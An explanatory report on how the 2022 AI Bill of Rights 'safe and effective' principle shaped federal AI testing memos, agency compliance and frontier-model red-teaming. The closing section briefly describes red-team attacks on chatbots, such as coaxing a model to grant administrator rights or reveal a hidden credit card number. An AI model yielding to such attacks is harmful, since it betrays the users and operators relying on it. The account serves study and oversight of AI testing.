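# The "Safe and Effective Systems" Principle of the 2022 AI Bill of Rights Blueprint and Later Pre-Deployment Testing of AI

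## The 2022 principle and the documents it is compared with

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* is a white paper about protecting people from harm by computer systems that make or shape decisions about them. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US president on science and technology, published it on October 4, 2022. The first of its five principles, "Safe and effective systems", says developers should test a system before releasing it, look for risks and reduce them, monitor the system in use, and let independent people evaluate it. In the four years since, the federal government and the largest AI companies have set up arrangements for testing AI before release. Some can be traced to the 2022 text, while others include similar steps but have different origins. The two groups are easy to confuse because they use nearly the same vocabulary.

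### A white paper without legal force

OSTP announced the Blueprint project in October 2021 and spent the following year collecting views through panel discussions, public listening sessions, a formal request for information and a public email address. Alondra Nelson, who ran the office for part of that time, led the drafting and the public and interagency review, according to the Center for American Progress in *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist then working at OSTP, was among the authors. She also contributed to the Biden administration's later, binding memo on federal agencies' use of AI, according to the author note in Friedler and Selbst (2025), *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*.

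OSTP described the Blueprint on its second page as "non-binding" and said it "does not constitute U.S. government policy". Neither the public nor any agency has to comply with it, and it changes no statute and creates no right enforceable in court. OSTP also wrote that the principles do not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including law enforcement and intelligence work. The principles would therefore have force only if other bodies chose to adopt them. *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (Axios) reports that, on the day of release, senior officials told reporters they expected enforcement sector by sector, with the health department, for example, overseeing AI in health care.

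The five principles are these:

- Safe and effective systems: protection from systems that are dangerous or do not work.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections: no unjustified difference in treatment or impact by race, sex, age, disability or another trait that the law protects.
- Data privacy: built-in safeguards against abusive data practices, and a say over how others use one's data.
- Notice and explanation: knowledge that an automated system is in use, and of how it contributed to an outcome.
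- Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback: a way to opt out where appropriate, and a person who can put a problem right.

OSTP designed the Blueprint's five principles to overlap. For example, tests for unequal results across demographic groups belong mainly to the second principle, Algorithmic Discrimination Protections, but the first, Safe and Effective Systems, also calls for reports that break error rates down by group.

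### What the first principle contains

"Safe" and "effective" cover different failures, and the cases OSTP chose to justify the principle show why it needed both words. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent study found that it performed worse than its designer claimed and fatigued staff with false alarms. In another case, a company put cameras in its delivery vans to score drivers. The system penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, and some lost bonuses as a result. Both systems worked poorly. The list also included a small tracking device that worked well for finding lost belongings, but stalkers used it to follow their victims.

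The White House page on the principle sets out expectations for developers, beginning with consultation. Developers should seek the public's views in every phase from design to maintenance, especially early on. They should consult directly with communities the system may affect, and with experts in the relevant field, civil rights and privacy. Companies may need to keep these consultations confidential before a launch, and police or security agencies may need to limit them. In every case, the developer should document the concerns raised and reconsider the system in light of them.

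The next step is testing, which should take place before deployment in conditions as close as possible to real use. A system that moves to a materially different setting may need new tests. Testers should account for any operator or reviewer who influences the outcome, and should combine automated and manual tests. The developer then compares the results with the procedure already in place, which is often a human one. The system must perform better than the human baseline, meaning existing human performance, before deployment and for as long as it runs. The possible results of testing must include a decision not to deploy.

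Under the Blueprint, developers should also identify and mitigate risks before deployment and continue to do so afterward. They should look for effects on people's rights, opportunities and access to services, including effects on people who never use the system, and they should consider deliberate misuse. Risks with a larger impact should get more attention. OSTP ruled out systems intended to violate the safety of others. If a system is found to do so unintentionally, it should not be used until the developer can mitigate the risk, and a system already launched may have to go back to an earlier version.

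Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use. Those who run it should measure the accuracy of its predictions without relying on a human operator's opinion of them. People should do some of the monitoring by hand in case the automated monitoring is faulty, and a previously working version should be available as a fallback.

Organizational oversight means that specific people or bodies are responsible for all of this. They should be senior enough to order a rollback promptly and to give risk enough weight against competing concerns. OSTP added that an independent ethics review before deployment may be appropriate in some cases.

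Under the principle, data should be relevant to the task and of high quality, and developers should document why each source is appropriate. A historical connection between the data and the outcome is not enough. Developers should also keep track of data produced by an algorithm, because such data can feed back into the system. OSTP gave the example of a police deployment algorithm that kept sending officers to neighborhoods they already visited regularly, including some without the highest crime rates, because it learned from past arrests and its own earlier predictions. Data from criminal justice, finance, employment and housing should get extra oversight before being reused for another purpose.

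OSTP's Blueprint says independent evaluation should be open to researchers, journalists, ethics review boards, inspectors general and third-party auditors. These evaluators should have timely access to the version that is ready for deployment, including "genuine, unfiltered access to the full system". Nobody should be able to withdraw that access without a reasonable and verified justification.

Finally, whoever develops or uses the system should publish regularly updated reports in plain language and in machine-readable form. These should cover the training data, consultation results, risk assessments, test results with error rates overall and by demographic group, and independent evaluators' findings. Where intellectual property, law enforcement or national security concerns might prevent publication, OSTP wanted the information to go to oversight bodies and civil liberties officers.

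### How much of it was new

Much of this was ordinary good practice by 2022, as OSTP acknowledged. It wrote that the expectations "often mirror existing practices for technology development", but also "go further". Friedler told a Brookings Institution event two months after the release that "we are not really breaking new ground", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The aim was to move the conversation "from principles into practice".

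OSTP named pre-deployment testing, ongoing monitoring and governance structures as the familiar expectations. Anything new is therefore more likely to be in the consultation of affected communities, the limits on data reuse, the evaluators' protected access and the public reports. This division is rough, since governments already consulted the public on some projects, as OSTP acknowledged. It still helps in judging whether the Blueprint influenced a later rule. A rule that requires testing before release and monitoring afterwards could have come from the Blueprint or from the practices the Blueprint drew on, and the resemblance alone does not show which. A rule that requires consultation with affected communities, or comparison of a system with the human procedure it would replace, is better evidence of influence. The best evidence is a shared author or a passage in which one document cites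 the other.

US law requires the maker of a new drug to show that it is safe and effective, but OSTP did not connect the principle's name to this requirement when explaining the principle. It mentioned the safety requirements for medical devices elsewhere in the Blueprint, as one example of existing law. Its model of regulation under this principle was the car industry, where federal standards and independent evaluation make vehicles safer without stopping manufacturers from innovating. A closer parallel is Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, which OSTP also discussed under the principle. The order requires AI in federal agencies to have nine qualities, which include being "accurate, reliable, and effective" and, next on the list, "safe, secure, and resilient".

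### Terms

OSTP defines an automated system as any system, software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, inform policy, collect data or otherwise interact with people. The definition covers both a simple formula that ranks job applicants and a large neural network. It excludes web hosting, data storage and similar background infrastructure. The principles apply only to systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services.

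Most of the later arrangements for private companies concern a far smaller class, frontier models. These are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as the ones behind the leading chatbots. The term has no settled legal definition. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden's main order on AI, used the related term "dual-use foundation model" for a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), is trained on broad data, and works across many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

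A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous, while a safeguard evaluation tests how well the protections around the model prevent misuse. Evaluators test these separately because a model may have a dangerous ability but usually refuse to use it. Under Executive Order 14110, a model counted as dual-use because of its capabilities, even if its developer had added safeguards against the dangerous uses.

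Red-teaming is a more adversarial kind of test. The same order defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". The tests often run under controlled conditions, with the model's developer taking part. Dedicated teams usually act as adversaries, looking for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior, limitations and ways the model could be misused. In the sepsis case, the performance testing that the Blueprint expects would measure how often the predictor is right about ordinary patients, whereas a red team would look for unusual records that cause serious errors.

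A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger protections or hold a model back. Companies set their thresholds in developer safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie evaluation results to protections and release decisions. Since June 2026 the US government has also had a procedure for setting a threshold. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' ability in cyber operations to decide which are "covered frontier models".

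### The later documents and where they stand

Only the first entry on this list is older than the Blueprint.

- December 2020: Executive Order 13960, on federal agencies' own use of AI outside national security and defense. President Biden left his predecessor's order in place, and the 2026 order on frontier models does not touch it.
- July 2023: voluntary commitments on safety that leading AI companies made to the White House. Fifteen companies had signed up by the end of that year and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The commitments have no legal force, and that announcement now sits in an archive that nobody updates.
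- September and December 2023: the first developer safety frameworks, from Anthropic and then OpenAI. Both companies have revised theirs since.
- October 30, 2023: Executive Order 14110, which among much else dealt with red-team tests of dual-use foundation models. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.
- March 2024: memo M-24-10 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. It set minimum practices, the steps that an agency must take before and during certain uses of AI. Its successor replaced it after a year.
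- April 2025: OMB memo M-25-21, that successor, which sets the minimum practices for agencies today.
- June 2, 2026: Executive Order 14409, on voluntary government access to frontier models before their release. It is in force, and the framework made under it remains unpublished.
- September 29, 2026: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, a set of voluntary promises by six companies. Their first deadlines fall on December 31, 2026.

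The two most recent entries are also the least settled. Executive Order 14409 was a surprise from an administration that had revoked Biden's order on its first day; legal commentary on Mondaq called it "a notable departure". It gave officials 60 days to design the access framework with developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others accepted the framework at a White House meeting in the first week of August, but its text was not made public (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). On September 9, a group of advocates asked the president to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Any comparison with the 2022 principle therefore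 has to rely on the order and press reports, without the terms that the companies accepted.

The Accord is a public, one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It creates no new regulatory requirements, though it leaves room for its measures to become law one day (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Executives signed for Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The December statements replace xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with his rocket company SpaceX. On December 3 the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines. Each company has until the end of the month to set up an internal team and bring in an outside auditor to check the safety of its models, and until January 31, 2027 to have minimum standards for its internal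 controls (Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

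## How the principle's wording became binding on federal agencies

For a year after its release, the Blueprint had little visible effect on the federal government. Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, searched the public records of the 15 federal departments and found that only five mentioned it by name: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve had done work in line with at least one of the five principles, but much of that work had started earlier or had another cause. The health department, for example, had issued a playbook on trustworthy AI in 2021, and the Treasury appointed a responsible AI official in December 2022 under its plan for complying with Executive Order 13960. They judged the Blueprint's impact on the departments to be "limited to non-existent". But they could detect only influence that officials acknowledged in public, and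 they noted that people who follow an advisory paper have no reason to cite it.

At the end of October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to turn parts of the Blueprint into rules.

### The instruction in Executive Order 14110

Section 10.1 of the order dealt with the government's own use of AI. In it the White House gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance with minimum practices for uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, OMB was to include practices "derived from" two documents: the Blueprint and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published in January 2023. The order named six:

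- consulting the public
- assessing data quality
- assessing and reducing discriminatory effects
- giving notice that AI is in use
- continuously monitoring and evaluating AI after deployment
- offering human review and remedies to people who receive an adverse decision

The passage of the order that directed OMB to the Blueprint lists consultation, data quality and monitoring, which all come under the Blueprint's first principle. It omits pre-deployment testing, which is central to that principle, although the order's general statement of policy called for ways to test systems "before they are put to use". OMB added the testing requirement when it wrote its guidance for agencies, which the word "including" before the list allowed it to do.

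The order's requirements for outside testing were weaker. OMB only had to make recommendations about external testing, red-teaming of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and similar content) and independent checks on vendors' claims. The order's rules on red-team reports from developers of powerful models were separate and had a different origin.

The Blueprint was not OMB's only source. Congress had told the office in 2020 to give agencies guidance on AI, and in 2022 it added that the guidance should take account of the principles in Executive Order 13960. OMB was slow to respond, and in 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, was still recommending that it issue the required guidance. By then a draft was close or already out. Vice President Harris announced a 26-page draft two days after Biden signed his 2023 executive order on AI.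 As Friedler and Selbst point out, OMB staff must have started work before the order existed. The order's reference to the Blueprint may have confirmed a decision the drafters had already made to use it as a model.

OMB named the harms that agencies had to guard against and took most of them from the Blueprint. It had several sources to draw on and could have followed NIST more closely, but the NIST framework lets each organization decide how much risk to accept, so an organization with a high tolerance can follow it and do very little. The Blueprint and OMB's guidance both apply to systems that affect civil rights and liberties, equal opportunities, or access to important services, and they list these categories in the same order. Both also spell out the civil rights category in the same words, "protections from discrimination, excessive punishment" and unlawful surveillance.

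### Two paragraphs on testing

OMB issued the guidance on March 28, 2024, the order's deadline, as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10. Friedler and Selbst print its paragraph on testing beside the Blueprint's and highlight the matching text. Friedler worked on both documents, so she knows how they were drafted, but she also has an interest in showing that the Blueprint mattered. Readers can check the comparison against the two texts.

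| | Blueprint (2022) | M-24-10 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Systems "should undergo extensive testing" | Agencies "must conduct adequate testing" |
| Purpose | Ensure the technology "will work in its real-world context" | Ensure the AI "will work in its intended real-world context" |
| Method | "should follow domain-specific best practices, when available" | The same words |
| People in the process | Account for "the roles of any human operators or reviewers" | Account for "feedback from human operators, reviewers, employees, and customers" |
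| Conditions | "mirror as closely as possible the conditions" of deployment | The same words |
| Comparison | Existing human performance is the baseline, before deployment and for the system's lifetime | None in this paragraph |
| Poor results | Not deploying must be a possible decision | Agency "should not use the AI" unless tests show the benefits and adequate control of the risks |
| No access to the code | Not covered | Query the service and observe its outputs, or have the vendor run the agency's test data |

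Of all the later documents that resemble the principle, M-24-10 has the clearest link to it. The evidence is an order that names the source, a contributor in common, and copied sentences. The idea of testing in realistic conditions could have arisen independently, but the shared wording probably did not. Both texts refer to "domain-specific best practices, when available", then give the same instruction to consider "both the specific technology used" and the people around it. OMB also cited the Blueprint in the memo as one place where agencies could find further good practices.

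The largest loss is the human baseline. OMB kept a weaker version in a different step of the memo, the impact assessment. If an agency could not quantify the expected benefit, its analysis had to "demonstrate that AI is better suited" to the task than the alternatives. An official can make that argument without measuring how well staff perform. Friedler and Selbst argue that OMB's requirements concern procedure more than results because a single technical office at OMB cannot oversee thousands of uses, from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide. The office therefore needs steps whose completion it can easily check. OMB may have dropped the human baseline because it would differ for each use, though neither Friedler nor Selbst makes that connection.

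OMB's main addition was the rule for testing a system without access to its code, models or data. Agencies need this rule more than the developer assumed in the Blueprint would, because agencies often buy their AI. According to *AI in Action*, the CIO Council's summary of the 2024 figures, agencies had developed only about half of their reported uses in-house.

The wording also became firmer between the draft and the final version. In the draft that the White House released for comment in November 2023, agencies had to show that a system would deliver its benefits and limit its risks only "to the extent practicable". OMB deleted that phrase. It also extended the compliance deadline from August 1 to December 1, 2024.

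### What agencies had to do

M-24-10 covered two kinds of AI. Safety-impacting AI could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets, while rights-impacting AI fell into the three categories that OMB had taken from the Blueprint. In both cases, the system's output had to serve as a principal basis for a decision or action. The Blueprint was broader and applied to any system with the potential to meaningfully affect people. OMB also excluded software that follows only rules written by humans, so the memo did not cover a hand-made scoring formula, which is an automated system under the Blueprint. It did cover simple statistical models that learn from data, such as those the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses to sort patients by health risk. The minimum practices did not apply to intelligence agencies, and the memo as a whole did not cover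 national security systems.

Agencies first had to complete an impact assessment. Officials had to record the system's purpose and its expected benefit, using measures such as cost, waiting time or risk to life. They had to identify the people it would affect most and the ways it could fail, including failures caused by the staff who used it. They also had to examine where the data came from, how well it represented the people concerned, and why it was relevant to the task. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, the agency was not to use the system. The assessment kept most of what the Blueprint had asked for on risks and data, but not its special oversight for reusing data from sensitive fields.

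M-24-10 required an independent evaluation after the impact assessment and real-world test. OMB kept the Blueprint's term but changed who does the evaluation and what they examine. The Blueprint's evaluators included researchers, journalists and third-party auditors, with direct access to the system. Under M-24-10, the evaluator was the agency's own Chief AI Officer, its AI oversight board or another of its offices. OMB required only that this reviewer "must not have been directly involved in the system's development". The reviewer had to read the documentation, including at least the impact assessment and test results, and confirm that the system worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. OMB did not require the reviewer to run the system. The Chief AI Officer was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, so the same person could be responsible for both promoting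 a system and independently evaluating it.

The November 2023 draft already made an agency office the evaluator, in almost identical words, so OMB did not retreat to this position because of public comments. The comments may have had some effect on a related point. In the draft, OMB encouraged agencies to write "external AI red teaming" into contracts for generative AI, but in the final memo it encouraged them to ask vendors for the results of "internal or external testing".

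Once a system was running, agencies had to watch for declining performance and for changes in its effects on rights and safety. At least once a year, and after any significant change, people had to review the system and repeat the real-world test, with oversight from an official who had not helped build or run it. Agencies also had to train operators, limit what the AI could do without a human, and describe the system in plain language in their public AI use case inventory.

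Consultation had a narrower scope in M-24-10 than in the Blueprint, where it is part of the first principle and applies to every covered system. M-24-10 made it one of the extra practices for rights-impacting AI, along with checks for discrimination, notice to people who received an adverse decision, a route of appeal and, where practicable, a way to opt out. An agency using AI to control a dam, for example, had to test the system but did not have to consult the people living downstream unless the system also affected their rights.

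The memo imposed a penalty, which a white paper could not do. Agencies had to apply the minimum practices by December 1, 2024, "or else stop using the AI" until they complied. OMB allowed two exceptions. An agency could request one extension of up to a year for a particular use, with a justification and a plan. Its Chief AI Officer could also waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer could not delegate that decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

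### The 2025 replacement

In January 2025, three days after revoking Executive Order 14110, President Trump ordered OMB to revise the memo. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, replaced it on April 3. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI, "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

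OMB kept most of the structure and the same definition of AI. Agencies must still test before deployment, assess impacts, obtain an independent review, monitor performance, train operators, provide human oversight and hear appeals. If a use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue" it. OMB merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI", which covers largely the same systems, but OMB no longer presumes that election systems and many uses in education are high-impact.

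Little of the Blueprint's language survived in the 2025 instruction on testing, which has two sentences. In the first, OMB tells agencies to develop pre-deployment testing and risk mitigation plans that "reflect expected real-world outcomes" and identify the expected benefits. The second is the rule about testing without access to the code, which OMB had written itself in 2024. It is the only sentence from the 2024 paragraph that OMB kept almost word for word. OMB dropped the phrases that the Blueprint and M-24-10 shared, on domain-specific best practices and on test conditions that mirror deployment. Agencies therefore had to comply fully with the principle's wording on testing for about four months.

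OMB no longer cites the Blueprint either. It bases M-25-21 on the two acts of Congress, Executive Order 13960 and Trump's January order. Several other requirements became looser:

- The independent reviewer is still someone inside the agency who took no part in development, but the review is now one part of the impact assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk, and that official may proceed despite them.
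- Human review of a running system is "periodic", with no annual minimum, and agencies must carry it out "where feasible".
- Agencies no longer have to notify people of an adverse decision made with AI or let them opt out.
- In place of consulting affected communities, agencies must give users and the public an option to submit feedback, where appropriate.
- Pilot programs of limited scale and duration are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them. In 2024 OMB had recommended pilots as the last stage of testing.
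- Any appropriate official can now declare that a use on the presumed list is not really high-impact, by notifying the Chief AI Officer in writing. Before, only the Chief AI Officer could decide this, after a documented risk assessment.

One change brought the requirements slightly closer to the Blueprint. Agencies must now assess a system's benefits "as compared to existing agency processes", whether or not they can quantify them, but they do not have to show that the system does better.

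Friedler and Selbst give two possible explanations for why OMB cut so much. The charitable one is that OMB was editing. The new memo has about 9,700 words, down from 14,700, and merging the two categories made some passages redundant. The first memo also had to teach agencies how to assess AI, which the second did not need to repeat. The other explanation is that OMB cut the detail to weaken the duty. If the administration did not care whether AI was clearly better than the alternatives, deleting the sentence on that point would quietly let agencies stop checking.

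Friedler and Selbst think the second reading is more likely for discrimination. The memo no longer uses the words "equity" and "bias", and it now addresses only discrimination that is already illegal. Weeks later, Trump declared in another order that liability for disparate impact, where a neutral rule falls harder on a protected group, violates the Constitution. Friedler and Selbst say it is hard to tell which reading is right for the impact assessments.

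The testing paragraph is also hard to interpret. The surviving sentence fits the editing explanation, since OMB kept a practical instruction and removed general advice. But a reviewer in 2024 could cite that advice to object that a test had not mirrored the conditions of use, while a reviewer in 2025 can rely only on the phrase "expected real-world outcomes." Whatever the motive, agencies can still test as carefully as before, but the change leaves more room for careless testing.

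The structure may have survived for reasons unrelated to the Blueprint. Friedler and Selbst note that Congress still required the guidance and that Executive Order 13960 was still in force. Some of the people were also the same, including Lynne Parker, a senior OSTP official in 2025 who had worked there under Biden and in Trump's first term. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, describes the 2025 version as a "more flexible, agency-driven model". The current requirement to test before deployment descends from the Blueprint through M-24-10, but Executive Order 13960, an older Republican order, also supports it, which probably helped it last.

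### How agencies complied

Neither memo gave the public a right to sue. OMB states in M-25-21 that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so enforcement depends on OMB and the agencies themselves. Most evidence of compliance comes from the inventories, which agencies fill in themselves.

The first test came at the end of 2024, and Friedler and Selbst compare two departments. The VA reported 229 uses of AI, 145 of which affected safety or rights, and it had extensions for almost all of those 145. Its evaluations of the systems without extensions were thorough. In its entry on a model that predicts suicide risk among veterans, the VA warned that doctors might rely on the model too much and admitted that its performance was "degrading over time". The Department of Justice reported 240 uses, 140 of which affected safety or rights. It took no extensions, and it listed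 the key risks as "None" for every system in operation that it had to assess. These included ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector known to raise false alarms, and biometric systems, a type of AI with documented problems of bias. The Justice Department was more compliant by a simple count of extensions, but its answers suggest that it was less compliant than the VA.

Reported use then grew quickly. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105 percent from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports growth of 69 percent across 41 agencies. The rates differ because the 2024 totals differ. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, puts that year's total at about 2,133, which matches the Brookings rate. Some of the increase is probably due to better reporting. NASA alone reported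 425 uses, up roughly 2,260 percent, according to FedScoop, a news site on government technology. Brookings also cautions that the inventories are inconsistent and leave out AI deployed through DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting initiative.

Only a small share of these uses has to meet the minimum practices. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies could certify common commercial tools together but had to report every high-impact use individually. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an independent database built from the official data, counts 445 high-impact uses. Agencies put another 110 in the category "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact", which is for systems that OMB's list covers but that agencies have declared exempt. Some of these exemptions are surely correct, since a system can work in a sensitive field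 without being a principal basis for any decision. Still, agencies exempted about one presumed high-impact use for every four they accepted as high-impact.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the 2025 memo's practices or stop using the systems, and this time OMB made no provision for extensions. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the deadline. The VA showed the most progress. It had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools for reading colonoscopies and breast exams, and had withdrawn or retired four others. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the requirements. It listed one high-impact system, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

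Other agencies' answers did not always match their records. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but the inventory showed that its monitoring procedures and independent review were unfinished. At the State Department, neither of the two remaining high-impact uses had any information about appeals. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The General Services Administration said it had not needed to end any use for noncompliance, but its inventory did not sort uses by risk.

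Some agencies complied by reclassifying systems as not high-impact, which removed the duty to test them. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management system, and the Energy Department did it for two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The new label is plausible for a general office assistant.

Waivers were rare. In the one FedScoop found in use, the Energy Department waived the independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had not posted updated inventories or answered FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security was then more than 50 days into a partial government shutdown. Its officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database. Quinn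 Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, noted that agencies had been working on these practices since March 2024, which he called "a pretty decent runway".

Auditors have found problems in the inventories. In 2023, before either memo, GAO found that fifteen agencies needed to correct theirs and that some listed projects did not involve AI, according to Biometric Update's *US agencies not complying with AI laws and rules*. A more recent GAO report concerned the Small Business Administration, which had used machine learning since at least 2021 to catch fraud in pandemic loans. The agency did not comply with the inventory law until the spring of 2026, FedScoop reports. It told GAO that by March 2025 it had shut down, paused or never deployed all 21 uses on its internal list from 2024.

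A 2026 GAO report on privacy found that without more direction from OMB, agencies' use of AI was more likely to expose sensitive data. It asked OMB to specify the known privacy risks and issue further guidance on best practices for evaluating and auditing AI models, according to ExecutiveGov. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published ten days after the April deadline, urged agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

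## Where red-teaming of frontier models came from

AI companies were already having people attack their unreleased models when OSTP published the Blueprint in October 2022. They had borrowed the method from computer security. A few months later, the Blueprint gave White House officials a reason to support a public version of the exercise. Its influence on the private tests that companies run before a release is much harder to find.

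### Adversarial testing before October 2022

Red-teaming dates from the 1960s, when the US military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. In such exercises, a red team looks for weaknesses in a system, and a blue team defends the system and fixes the weaknesses found. Computer security specialists and airport security testers adopted the practice, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). Software companies also began paying outsiders a "bounty" for each security bug they reported.

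Both habits reached AI before the Blueprint. Microsoft hired a head for its AI red team in 2020. A year later Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran Twitter's AI ethics team, helped bring a bounty for finding algorithmic bias to DEF CON, the annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, according to Fortune's *White House is working with hackers to jailbreak ChatGPT's safeguards* (2023). By August 2022 OpenAI had its own red-teamer, and the researcher Stella Biderman had tested the first release of the image generator Stable Diffusion for its maker, Stability AI. Sven Cattell, who founded AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists at DEF CON, gives these details in its *Generative Red Team Recap*.

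Researchers at the leading labs had also begun to publish on red-teaming. In February 2022, Ethan Perez and others at DeepMind described using one language model to write test questions that drew tens of thousands of offensive replies from another. At the end of August, Anthropic published an account of red-teaming by crowdworkers, with a dataset of almost 39,000 attacks. That month OpenAI also began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4, about seven months before it released the model.

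The companies therefore cannot have taken the practice from the Blueprint. The Blueprint could still have influenced how they, or the government, used red-teaming afterwards.

### The public exercise at DEF CON

The strongest link between the Blueprint and red-teaming is an August 2023 event where more than two thousand people tried to make chatbots misbehave. The idea was older than the Blueprint. Cattell and his colleagues began planning after the August 2022 DEF CON convention, at first for image generators only. DEF CON's organizers told them to find AI companies willing to take part. A few were interested until OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and its users began posting its failures online. After that, Cattell writes, the companies' lawyers and communications staff saw the hackers as more people who would publicize failures, and by the end of January 2023 he and his colleagues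 had decided to cancel.

Austin Carson, founder of the nonprofit SeedAI, revived the plan and arranged a trial in March at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, where Cattell met an OSTP official. According to Cattell, OSTP liked the event because it fitted the AI Bill of Rights, and with its support the companies began to agree. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* also reports that the White House's involvement was needed to persuade them. The Blueprint probably did not cause the exercise, but it gave OSTP more reason to help, and without it the companies might have stayed away.

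The White House announced the event on May 4, 2023, and tied it to the Blueprint. According to its fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), participants would "explore how the models align with the principles and practices" in the Blueprint and in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. On a call with reporters beforehand, officials had also described the Blueprint's values as a standard for judging the models (White House, *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements*, 2023). The AI Village, one of the organizers, used more cautious wording in its own announcement (2023), calling the event "aligned with the goals" of the two documents.

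OSTP then helped design the challenges. Alan Mislove, an assistant director there, wrote afterwards that the event was "based on the risks outlined" in the Blueprint and the NIST framework. But in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) credited the method to cybersecurity, where outsiders had long used it to find new risks.

Participants each had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to attempt up to 21 challenges, in random order, against models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The organizers hid which company had made which model. Over two and a half days 2,244 people took part, according to the organizers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. They included 220 community college students and others from 18 states, and more than 60 residents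 of Greenwood, a historic Black district of Tulsa. The organizers had sought out people whom technology companies rarely consult, so the event also came close to the consultation that the Blueprint asks for.

The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, match every challenge to one or more of the Blueprint's principles. Fourteen of the 21 challenges are labeled "Safety and Effectiveness". These include getting a model to make arithmetic errors, to invent a mountain range, to explain how to follow someone secretly, and, in the role of a company's systems administrator, to grant the player administrator rights. The matching was loose. For example, economic misinformation comes under safety and effectiveness, while political misinformation comes only under discrimination. The press release mentioned all five principles, but no challenge is labeled with human alternatives and fallback.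 Several challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number, are common at hacking contests, and the organizers could have written them without the Blueprint.

Participants submitted 6,384 conversations that they thought had succeeded, and the judges accepted 2,702, or about 42 percent (the slides give 45.39 percent, which does not match their own counts). The accepted conversations were 15.5 percent of all 17,469 conversations, the figure in Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024). Neither percentage shows how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use, since the participants were trying to make it fail. The total also combines quite different products, since some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied a model with extra layers of protection.

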